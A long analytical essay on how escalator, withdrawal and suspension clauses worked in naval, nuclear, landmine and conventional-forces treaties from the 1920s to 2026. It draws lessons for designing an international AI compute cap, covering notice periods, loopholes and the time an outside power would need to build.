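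Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty offered little to a state worried about its security, since any other party could block a change to the treaty. But it also scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. A compute cap would need a similar scheduled review as algorithms improve.

Article 21 set no maximum for an increase, but the other parties could match it proportionally. This let a party gain on an outside power while keeping the balance between the treaty partners intact. If Britain added 40,000 tons to its 150,000 tons of destroyers, an increase of 27 per cent, the United States could add 40,000 tons and Japan about 28,000.

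The drafters of the 1936 treaty were more careful. Article 6(2) set a fixed ceiling, so everyone knew in advance how large a cruiser the clause could allow. Article 26 barred a party from departing from the limits because another party was building within them, which prevented two signatories from citing each other's lawful construction in turn. Article 25 required a period of consultation between the notice and the departure, with the stated aim of keeping the departure as small as possible.

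The Second London treaty had no general right of withdrawal and ran until the end of 1942. In peacetime, a state that used Article 25 could build a larger ship, but it still had to report the ship's details before laying the keel. According to Naval Gazing, a party could in theory declare the whole treaty void if its security required it, but the text is narrower than that in peacetime.

### Japan rejects the ratio

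Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Under Article XXIII, this one notice ended the treaty for all five powers. Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, delivered the notice and explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and abolish "aggressive" warships or limit them as far as possible.

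This was an objection to the treaty's terms, not a response to an outsider's build-up. According to Naval Gazing, Japanese planners calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in their home waters, and the Washington ratio gave them 60. An escalator clause that preserves the ratio cannot satisfy a state that objects to the ratio itself.

At the conference that followed in London, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all the main navies. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee in May 1936 that this would have changed the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (testimony reproduced by the online archive ibiblio). The other delegations refused to negotiate on that basis, and Japan left within weeks. Any treaty the remaining countries signed would therefore not bind Japan's navy, the strongest in the western Pacific.

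### Britain and Japan use Article 21 in 1936

In the spring of 1936 the London treaty of 1930 had only months left, but Britain still had to scrap old ships to meet its totals on the treaty's last day, and the Admiralty wanted to keep them. On 21 May, Lord Stanley told the Commons that Britain was negotiating to keep an extra 40,000 tons of destroyers (Hansard, 1936). That meant 37 ships, all more than 12 years old.

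Britain first sought a friendly understanding, but the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, thought it better to use the escalator clause, Article 21. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, Hull reserved the American right to keep a proportionate amount of destroyer tonnage if Britain did so. On 15 July Britain told Washington and Tokyo that it intended to invoke the clause, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Strength* (1936).

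Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, had asked in May which tribunal would settle whether the treaty obliged Britain to destroy five serviceable cruisers as well. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, replied that no tribunal existed to decide whether a party could use Article 21 (Hansard, 1936). The government later decided to keep the cruisers too. Sir Samuel Hoare, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons on 17 December that no power would wish to scrap serviceable vessels when the international situation was deteriorating (Hansard, 1936).

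Japan was entitled to match the British increase in destroyers, but in response it asked to use part of that allowance for submarines, which the clause didn't provide for. The New Zealand Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1937) reported that the Americans objected to the transfer. Washington suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself, and Japan agreed. Its embassy cited the requirements of national defence "in the present international situation", according to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*. The United States accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it invoked Article 21.

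The Press' *British and Japanese Naval Policy* (1936) reported that on 28 December Britain gave formal notice for five light cruisers and Japan for 15,598 tons of submarines. The next day Saito informed Washington that Japan would also keep an old cruiser, the *Tsushima*, in response to the five British cruisers. The tonnage limits expired on 31 December.

The procedure worked in the sense that every party used it and none accused another of a breach. But the parties had come to apply its trigger very loosely. Article 21 required new construction by an outside power, yet Hoare cited a general deterioration when he explained the decision to Parliament, and the United States did not ask Japan in its reply which foreign ships had caused its need. With no tribunal and only days left in the treaty, the United States had little reason to ask. In an agreement with ten years to run, the same leniency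 would let parties exceed the limit whenever international conditions worsened, rather than only in response to a specific threat.

The submarines also exposed a weakness in the right to match. The other parties could keep a proportionate amount, but Britain had no surplus over the treaty figure. It had 36 modern submarines totalling 44,769 tons and 13 worn-out ones, according to *Japanese Navy*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. The weakness hardly mattered in this case. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* records Sir Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office telling Bingham that Britain did not find the old Japanese boats very alarming. Under a compute cap, though, a party with idle chips could use a right to match within days, while a party without them might need a year.

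### The Anglo-German submarine clause

Britain had meanwhile accepted a more generous clause in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935. The agreement let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength, far more than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. One critic in the Commons called it "rearmament with a vengeance", according to Hansard's *Admiralty Office*.

The notes exchanged by Germany and Britain set a separate rule for submarines. Germany had a right to as much submarine tonnage as the British Commonwealth but undertook not to exceed 45 per cent of it. If Germany judged that a situation had arisen that made more necessary, it could exceed that limit, up to parity, after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion" with Britain. The clause did not require an outside event to occur first or the discussion to end in agreement.

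Germany claimed the higher figure in December 1938 and denounced the entire agreement the following April, even though the agreement allowed it to escalate lawfully. This is weak evidence against escalator clauses in general, because Hitler left more because of British policy towards Germany than because of submarines. It does show that such a clause does little to restrain a government that has already decided to rearm.

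### The 1938 escalation

The Second London treaty's limit on gun size was the first to loosen, and it did so automatically. The 14-inch maximum would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Early that year, Britain planned to tell Japan that it had to decide whether to be the only government opposed, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose. Navy General Board, a naval-history site, points out that the 35,000-ton limit on displacement had no such automatic increase. Raising it required a party to invoke Article 25.

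Early in 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan about reports that it was building larger battleships. On 12 February Japan declined to answer, arguing in a passage quoted by ibiblio that merely exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament while there were no limits on quantity. Japanese naval circles later said more bluntly that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past. Their reason illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

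Japan's silence created a legal problem because Article 25 applied only if a non-party had in fact authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. At a meeting in London on 1 March, the French representative, Roger Cambon, said that his government had been unable to establish this with certainty. He warned of "grave consequences" for France if construction began on battleships of more than 35,000 tons. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Japanese ambassador had meanwhile asked the Foreign Office what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British answered that Japan would have to state that it had built no ships outside the limits and had no present intention of doing so, give its maximum tonnages and calibres, and warn of any change. British officials wanted to invoke the clause at once and use the three months for these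 talks.

The US Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and for every type of ship, while Davis wanted to act jointly with Britain and only for the ships the United States meant to build. Davis also doubted that Washington could certify what Japan was building, so he preferred Article 26, which required no proof of foreign construction. But Article 26 did not permit the ships the Navy wanted. Moffat noted in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that it covered only the current year's programme, while Article 25 lifted the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's term.

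Hull set out the American position on 8 March, with President Roosevelt's approval. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits, but that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. He wanted no upper limit on size or guns. A few days later he accepted Article 25, although he still thought Article 26 was legally safer. To address the lack of convincing evidence, Hull proposed wording in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* which said that the refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received. He added that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

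Britain and the United States sent notes along these lines and published them on 1 April. The British note said that Japan had refused to give assurances, so Britain had to regard the reports as substantially correct. France did not invoke the clause and said it would do so only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. Japan did not intend to reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938).

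The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how likely a government with nothing to hide would be to refuse as well. Suppose that officials thought it equally likely, before they asked, that Japan was or was not building oversized ships, and that a government with such ships would refuse to answer 95 times in 100. If a government without them would refuse only 10 times in 100, a refusal raises the probability that Japan was building them from 50 to 90 per cent. If it would refuse 60 times in 100, because it values secrecy for its own sake, the probability rises only to 61 per cent. Japan had given reasons for secrecy that could apply whether or not it had anything to hide, so the weaker inference was the fairer one from the refusal alone. Any stronger conclusion had to rest on the separate reports of large ships.

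The parties were right to conclude that Japan was building beyond the treaty limits. Japan had begun the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and started a sister ship in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, so both exceeded even the higher tonnage limit that the parties later adopted.

After three months of consultation, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the maximum displacement of a capital ship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the limit on gun calibre at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on, according to Hansard (1938). Britain declared that it did not intend "for the present" to build a capital ship of more than 40,000 tons, and hoped that the other European powers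 would do the same. Britain also signed a similar protocol with Germany that day and was waiting for an answer from the Soviet Union, with which it had another naval agreement.

### Did the clauses delay the collapse, record it or speed it up?

Some of those involved in 1938 expected escalation to make matters worse. Davis thought that escalating alone and in every category would make a future disarmament treaty much harder to negotiate. After the notes of April, Japanese naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the United States exceeded 35,000 tons. But the clause can't have caused Japan's decision to build bigger ships, because Japan had already made it. The *Yamato* had been under construction for months by then, and *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reports that Japan's Navy Minister had discussed a new building programme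 for 1937 and 1938 as early as December 1936.

The French worry is harder to dismiss, because a Japanese build-up in the Pacific raised the limit in Europe, where Germany could now also lawfully build ships of 45,000 tons. Cambon had asked his partners to leave most of the treaty unchanged among the powers that observed it. Britain's promise to stay at 40,000 tons partly met this request, but it was only a statement of present intention. An AI agreement with several members could have the same problem if a build-up by one member's rival outside the agreement raised the limit for everyone.

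Christopher Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) gives more support to the view that the naval system collapsed for other reasons and the clauses only reflected this. It concludes that the system failed to halt rivalry and that its breakdown showed the vulnerability of limits that were not comprehensive, either geographically or technically. On this view, once Japan was outside the system, the remaining parties could only decide how far to follow Japan. The events of 1936 fit this well, since the clause then did little more than let governments keep old ships they would otherwise have had to scrap just before the treaty expired.

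Naval Gazing is much more favourable, calling the treaties a successful effort to halt an arms race. Part of its argument is that the American and British governments would not have paid for much larger fleets anyway, which weakens the claim that the limits halted the race. Hall and the blog both assess the treaties as a whole, without separating out the escalator clauses, so the case that these clauses delayed the treaties' collapse depends mainly on the diplomatic record.

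That record contains one good piece of evidence for delay. In March the United States wanted no limit on ship size or guns, but by the end of June it had accepted limits on both. It may not have given up much on size, since Papers Past's *Naval Limitation* carried a report in mid-February that the Americans were planning ships of 45,000 tons. Even so, the consultation kept a common maximum and the exchange of building plans in force among the remaining parties, when the United States would otherwise probably have acted alone. War began in Europe fourteen months later, so it is unknown whether the new limit would have lasted.

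Most plausibly, Japan's departure did the serious damage and Article 25 then gained some time among the states that stayed, partly because battleships are slow to build. The first American battleship designed to the new limit, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, almost five years after the notes of April 1938, so the three months of consultation took up about 5 per cent of the interval. Finke reports data-centre schedules of four to twelve months, and on those the same consultation would take up between a quarter and three quarters of the time an outsider needed to build.

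## What happened when states used their right to withdraw?

Most of the main arms-control treaties of the nuclear age have no escalator clause and give a threatened state only a right to withdraw. Since 1993, governments have invoked that right in treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defences, medium-range missiles and landmines. Each treaty required several months' notice and an explanation, so these cases give some idea of how useful those two requirements are.

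### What the supreme-interests clause requires

The best-known supreme-interests clause is Article X of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). All members of the treaty except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

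The state that wants to leave therefore decides for itself whether its reasons meet the treaty's conditions. No court or committee reviews the decision, and although the Security Council receives the notice, Article X gives it no power to refuse. The events the state cites need only be grave enough and related to the treaty's subject. A neighbour's nuclear test is clearly related and a banking crisis clearly isn't, but most real grievances fall somewhere in between.

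Later treaties adapted the formula. (Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty text has three.)

| Treaty | Grounds for leaving | Who receives the notice | Notice period | If the state is at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Supreme interests, with a statement of events | All parties and the Security Council | 3 months | No special rule |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The same | The other party | 6 months | No special rule |
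| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The same | The other party | 6 months | No special rule |
| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | None specified, but a full explanation of the reasons | All parties, the UN as keeper of the treaty, and the Security Council | 6 months | Exit waits until the conflict ends |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Similar to the NPT | The UN as keeper of the treaty | 12 months | The state stays bound until the conflict ends |

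*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an AI treaty whose Article XV also uses this wording, but with 12 months' notice to withdraw.

### North Korea pauses its notice, then claims that one day is left

*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance. The country did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The agency soon found discrepancies in what North Korea had reported, and in February 1993 it demanded special inspections at two plutonium storage sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

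The other parties responded during the next three months. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement, and on 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" it to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it and to accept normal inspections at seven declared sites, according to an account on a United Nations website.

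North Korea had only suspended its withdrawal, and the IAEA records that it could carry out only limited inspections there in 1993 and 1994. In April 1994, the DPRK Foreign Ministry (1994) claimed that this temporary suspension gave North Korea a "unique status", and objected to full inspections on that ground. North Korea and the United States nevertheless concluded the Agreed Framework later that year. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production under IAEA verification, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when reports of a secret uranium programme emerged and the United States stopped the oil shipments.

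In the second crisis, North Korea acted before it gave notice. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December 2002, and they had left by 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) lists its grievances: President Bush had named the country as part of an "axis of evil", Washington had allegedly singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and the IAEA had passed two resolutions against it. In the same statement, North Korea denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons. When reporters asked why it needed to leave if its plans were peaceful, its envoy at the United Nations said that the withdrawal followed American nuclear threats.

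According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, North Korea defended the immediate exit by arguing that only one day of notice remained, because it had stopped its 1993 notice one day before the deadline. The argument is weak because the NPT has no procedure for pausing a notice. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but the state would then have to start the notice period again to withdraw. If North Korea were right, any party could give notice, suspend it on the last day and keep a one-day exit available indefinitely. An AI treaty with a four-month notice period would have the same loophole unless it stated that a notice must either run without interruption or lapse.

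Du Preez and Potter report that most observers expected North Korea's withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, three months after the announcement, although the governments that keep the treaty's official records had not confirmed this. The withdrawal remained in dispute after that date. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

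The legal uncertainty did not slow the nuclear programme. Within the three-month notice period, North Korea restarted a reactor and reportedly began moving spent fuel to a plant that could extract plutonium from it. Washington called the withdrawal "not unexpected", according to Dawn's *N. Korea withdraws from NPT* (2003). Japan's prime minister urged North Korea to reverse the decision immediately (*Comment by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi Concerning North Korea's withdrawal*, 2003). The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, but China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the notice period expired, and its president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern". North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

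Withdrawal also removed the legal basis for inspection. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the inspection agreement stayed in force only while North Korea was a party to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, the other parties lost their right to inspections just as they needed them more.

### The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

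The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to shoot down long-range missiles. Its preamble links limits on defences to curbing the race in offensive missiles, since a state that expects its rival to intercept some of its missiles has a reason to build more. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Neither side could defend its whole territory, even against a third country.

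President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a public statement separate from the formal notice, quoted by Finke, Bush said that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". He also cited how far the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. Russian cheating was not the reason. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the United States left to develop and deploy the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, a missile defence system.

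The parties could already discuss threats of this kind in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, which was to consider "possible changes in the strategic situation", and in the joint review required every five years. But the commission could not authorise a departure from the limits, and an amendment needed Russia's consent. If the treaty had included a clause like Article 25 of the Second London naval treaty, the United States could have notified Russia that it was building a larger defence against third states and left the rest of the treaty in force.

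A clause that allowed only more interceptors might not have been enough for Washington, because it would have left in place the ABM Treaty's bans on developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. An escalator clause therefore has to cover the kind of restriction that a state is likely to find intolerable, and negotiators have to guess decades ahead what that will be.

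During the six months of notice, the United States and Russia negotiated a new treaty on offensive weapons, which they signed in May 2002. Russia said that it did not feel threatened but called the withdrawal "a mistake". On 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never entered into force. Restraint was probably safe for Russia, because a small defence could not stop an arsenal as large as its own. But in March 2018 President Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The end of a limit can therefore look harmless for years if the other side needs that long to develop its response.

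### The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its withdrawal clause is the same as the ABM Treaty's, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States accused Russia of cheating and objected to the growing missile force of a country outside the treaty.

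The alleged breach was a cruise missile called the 9M729. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that, according to US intelligence, Russia disguised the breach by testing the missile in two ways. Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for a missile intended for ships or aircraft, and then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a prohibited range. Russia replied that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range, and it accused the United States of violations, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes.

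According to press reports, the United States suspected Russia of a violation as early as 2008. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result, and by then Russia had apparently begun to deploy the missile. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. According to the White House (2019), China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the range that the treaty banned for its parties.

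In December 2018 the United States formally gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. When officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The American officials answered that an inspection could not show how far a missile could fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729.

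On 2 February the United States gave its six months' notice and suspended its obligations because of Russia's material breach. Russia suspended its participation the same day, so neither government accepted a duty to observe the ban at any point in the notice period. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had prohibited. The Pentagon had begun preparatory work on such missiles after a policy review in December 2017, and considered that work compatible with the treaty.

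A notice period constrains a state only if the state has no quicker way to stop complying. The INF Treaty required six months' notice for withdrawal, but the general law of treaties let a state that alleged a material breach stop complying at once. An AI treaty with a four-month notice period would have the same gap, and the gap would matter more because a developer could finish a large training run within four months. The drafters could require an inspectors' report before a party suspends on grounds of breach, though a government that trusted its own intelligence reports might not wait for one.

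The United States had to give reasons for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but its account was incomplete. In its notice, quoted in *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the State Department cited only Russia's non-compliance as the "extraordinary events" behind the withdrawal and promised that the treaty would survive if Russia eliminated the missile that violated it. Trump had also cited China, and the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". It is unclear whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied while China's force kept growing. Russia was also concerned about China and had proposed expanding the treaty more than a decade earlier. China regretted the American decision but refused to join an expanded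 treaty.

The months before the notice helped the United States win its allies' support. European governments were reportedly dismayed when Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018. The 60-day offer followed consultations with the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and others, and by February NATO's secretary general could say that all the allies supported the decision. Merkel blamed Russia's violations but complained that the two powers had cancelled a treaty essentially designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there". An AI limit between the United States and China would put many countries in the same position, protected by an agreement they had no power to keep in force.

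The withdrawal also did not need approval at home. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* explains that a president can decide that supreme interests are in jeopardy and give notice without consulting Congress.

### Five European states leave the landmine convention

The Ottawa convention bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states had joined by 2025, but Russia, China and the United States had not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw in 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Ottawa Treaty*. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Withdrawal requires six months' notice, so the five states must have given it between June and August 2025.

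All five states cited the threat from Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced its plan to withdraw two weeks later for similar reasons. None of the five accused another party of cheating. They had accepted the ban even though Russia had never joined it, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they judged that the ban put them at a greater disadvantage than before.

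Pierini (2025) argues that withdrawal on national security grounds lacks sufficient legal justification and undermines the core principles of humanitarian law. The humanitarian objection is serious, but the legal claim is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text. Article 20, quoted in Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" and requires a full explanation. It does not list acceptable reasons or require extraordinary events. A state therefore met the article's requirements by explaining its fear of Russia, filing the papers and waiting six months.

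Other parties could criticise the withdrawals but not delay them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in June 2025 that he was gravely concerned. Norway, which also borders Russia, regretted Finland's decision and stayed in the convention. Its choice is some evidence against the idea that the threat alone forced the others out, though Norway's short border in the far north is easier to defend than Finland's, which runs for more than 1,300 kilometres. None of the five reversed its decision during the notice period. The debate that might have changed their minds was already over, because their parliaments had voted before they gave notice.

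### Should a state be able to leave during a war?

If a state leaving the Ottawa convention is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends. According to Finke, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule with 12 months' notice. That rule is untested, because no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty and no party has tried to leave it.

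Under the naval treaties, by contrast, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. The two approaches suit different purposes. A landmine ban protects civilians during and after wars, so it would achieve very little if it lapsed whenever a war began. The naval limits preserved a balance and saved money in peacetime, and a navy fighting for survival had little use for either. An AI limit could serve both purposes. If the parties fear a system that nobody can control, the danger is at least as great in wartime, which is a reason to bar exit. If they mainly want to keep a balance between rivals, a right to suspend is more realistic.

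Barring a withdrawal from taking effect during a war may achieve little against a government that thinks its survival is at stake. President Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa convention, but the withdrawal could not take effect while the war continued, so in July Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected. The bar kept Ukraine formally in the convention, but Ukraine no longer accepted its obligations.

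A wartime bar on withdrawal also gives states that fear war a reason to leave early. Suppose a government puts the chance of war at 1 per cent a month. If it gives notice now, there is about a 6 per cent chance that war will begin during the six-month notice period and trap it in the treaty. If it waits until the monthly risk reaches 5 per cent, that chance is about 26 per cent. With a 12-month notice period, the two figures are 11 and 46 per cent. A longer notice period therefore gives states more reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, when the danger might still pass. This may have influenced the five European states, although they publicly justified leaving by citing the threat itself.

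### Did notice and reasons buy any time?

Only the 1993 notice led to a bargain. The deadline focused both governments' attention, and the pause that followed made the Agreed Framework possible. A less favourable reading is that North Korea never meant to leave in 1993 and gave notice to gain leverage. It did obtain American concessions on energy, and when it announced its second withdrawal a decade later, it made further demands, including a non-aggression pact. If so, the notice period helped because North Korea wanted something the United States could give.

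The other departing governments wanted things that their treaty partners could not or would not provide. In 2001 Russia could not remove the missile threats that Bush described. In 2019 Russia could have destroyed the 9M729, but it denied any violation, and it could do nothing about China's missiles. In 2025 no party to the Ottawa convention could make Russia less threatening. Notice gave the remaining parties time to prepare, but the departing governments had already decided to leave when they gave it.

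The explanations had even less effect, since nobody had the power to reject them. In its 2019 notice, the United States at least specified what Russia had to do, so everyone could see whether Russia had done it. A treaty could require any withdrawing state to declare what would persuade it to stay. Governments might answer dishonestly or name an impossible condition, but the other parties would still learn whether they had anything to negotiate about.

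These cases may also make the requirements to give notice and reasons look less effective than they are, because they cover only governments that decided to leave. Others may have considered withdrawing but stayed because they could not defend it in public or feared the response during the notice period, and such decisions leave little record. Du Preez and Potter worried in 2003 that North Korea's exit might set off further defections from the NPT, although they thought it unlikely in the short term. By Finke's count, no other state has withdrawn from the NPT, and none has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which has a similar clause with three months' notice. Many of these states also had allies to protect them or did not want the banned weapons, so the clauses can't fully explain why they stayed.

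If a non-party had a large data centre, the signatories of an AI cap would be in much the same position as the parties to the ABM Treaty and the Ottawa convention. Four months' notice would give them time to prepare for one member's departure, or to agree on a higher cap that might keep it in, but the data centre would remain.

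## Why did some limits fail through suspension, expiry or a failure to revise them?

A limit can stop working years before anyone formally withdraws from it, or end without a withdrawal. Russia stopped applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) more than 15 years before it gave notice to leave. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no notice period, and the United States ended its participation in a day.

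### Ceilings for two blocs, one of which disappeared

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It allowed each group 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and gave both the same limits on artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, credits it with helping to destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though other estimates start at 50,000. The treaty was meant to make a large surprise attack difficult, so it also restricted where the weapons could be. Four concentric zones centred on Germany had their own limits, and a special zone covered the "flanks", the border areas of the Soviet Union, Turkey and Norway.

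The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force in 1992, but the treaty still counted their former members as one group. The Pact's non-Soviet members had tank quotas totaling 6,850, and by 2004 all of those countries or their successors had joined NATO. Grouped by actual alliance, the quotas then allowed NATO countries 26,850 tanks and the former Soviet republics 13,150, although the negotiators had intended 20,000 for each side.

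After NATO's enlargement, the treaty's balance between two groups of countries meant little, because a third of one group's quota belonged to the other side's allies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejects the argument that enlargement could put allied equipment above the agreed limits. That seems legally right, because the ceilings applied to the groups listed in the treaty, not to NATO. NATO countries also had far fewer tanks than the treaty allowed. An AI agreement that gave one computing quota to the United States and its partners and another to China and its partners would lose its balance in the same way if a country with large data centres changed sides.

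The flank limits caused trouble first. After the Soviet Union broke up, the boundaries of the flank zone ran through Russia and Ukraine and restricted where each could move its own forces. Russia was also fighting in Chechnya, inside the zone. In May 1996 the parties agreed to a Flank Document, which redrew the zone but kept its numerical limits. If a zone may hold 1,000 tanks and the parties remove a district that contains 300, the owner can keep those 300 where they are and station another 300 in the rest of the zone without renegotiating the limit.

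This revision was narrow and entered into force within a year. At least one party, Armenia, resisted tying it to other disputes. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records its position that a dispute over unaccounted-for weapons could not be "legally or procedurally linked" to the flank agreement.

### The revision that never took effect

Redrawing the flanks left the two groups in place. NATO decided in December 1996 to invite new members, and early the next year the parties began negotiating a broader revision, which they adopted at a summit in Istanbul in November 1999. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the adapted treaty would have replaced the group ceilings with a ceiling for each country and another for each territory. It would also have opened the treaty to other European states, and allowed a state to station forces on another's territory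 only with the host's prior consent or a UN Security Council resolution.

At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia. President Clinton said he would send the adapted treaty to the Senate once Russian forces had fallen to its flank levels, a condition inspectors could check. By 2002 the NATO members were refusing to ratify until Russia kept its promises on Moldova and Georgia as well. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified, and Ukraine never formally deposited its ratification.

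NATO had a serious argument for its new condition, since the adapted treaty itself required a host's consent to foreign troops and Russia had troops in countries that wanted them gone. But the condition made ratification depend on the status of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Trans-Dniester, three breakaway regions whose future no arms-control body could settle. Russia reduced its munitions in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the dispute continued. Meanwhile the old version of the treaty, which Russia liked less than the adapted one, stayed in force.

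In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference and made six demands, including lower NATO holdings and at least provisional use of the adapted treaty. None won full support. NATO members were preparing a package of concessions when President Putin announced in July that Russia would suspend the CFE Treaty, effective 150 days later. The treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice but had no procedure for suspension. From 12 December Russia stopped sending detailed data and notifications and ended inspections. It continued to provide overall totals as a sign of "good will".

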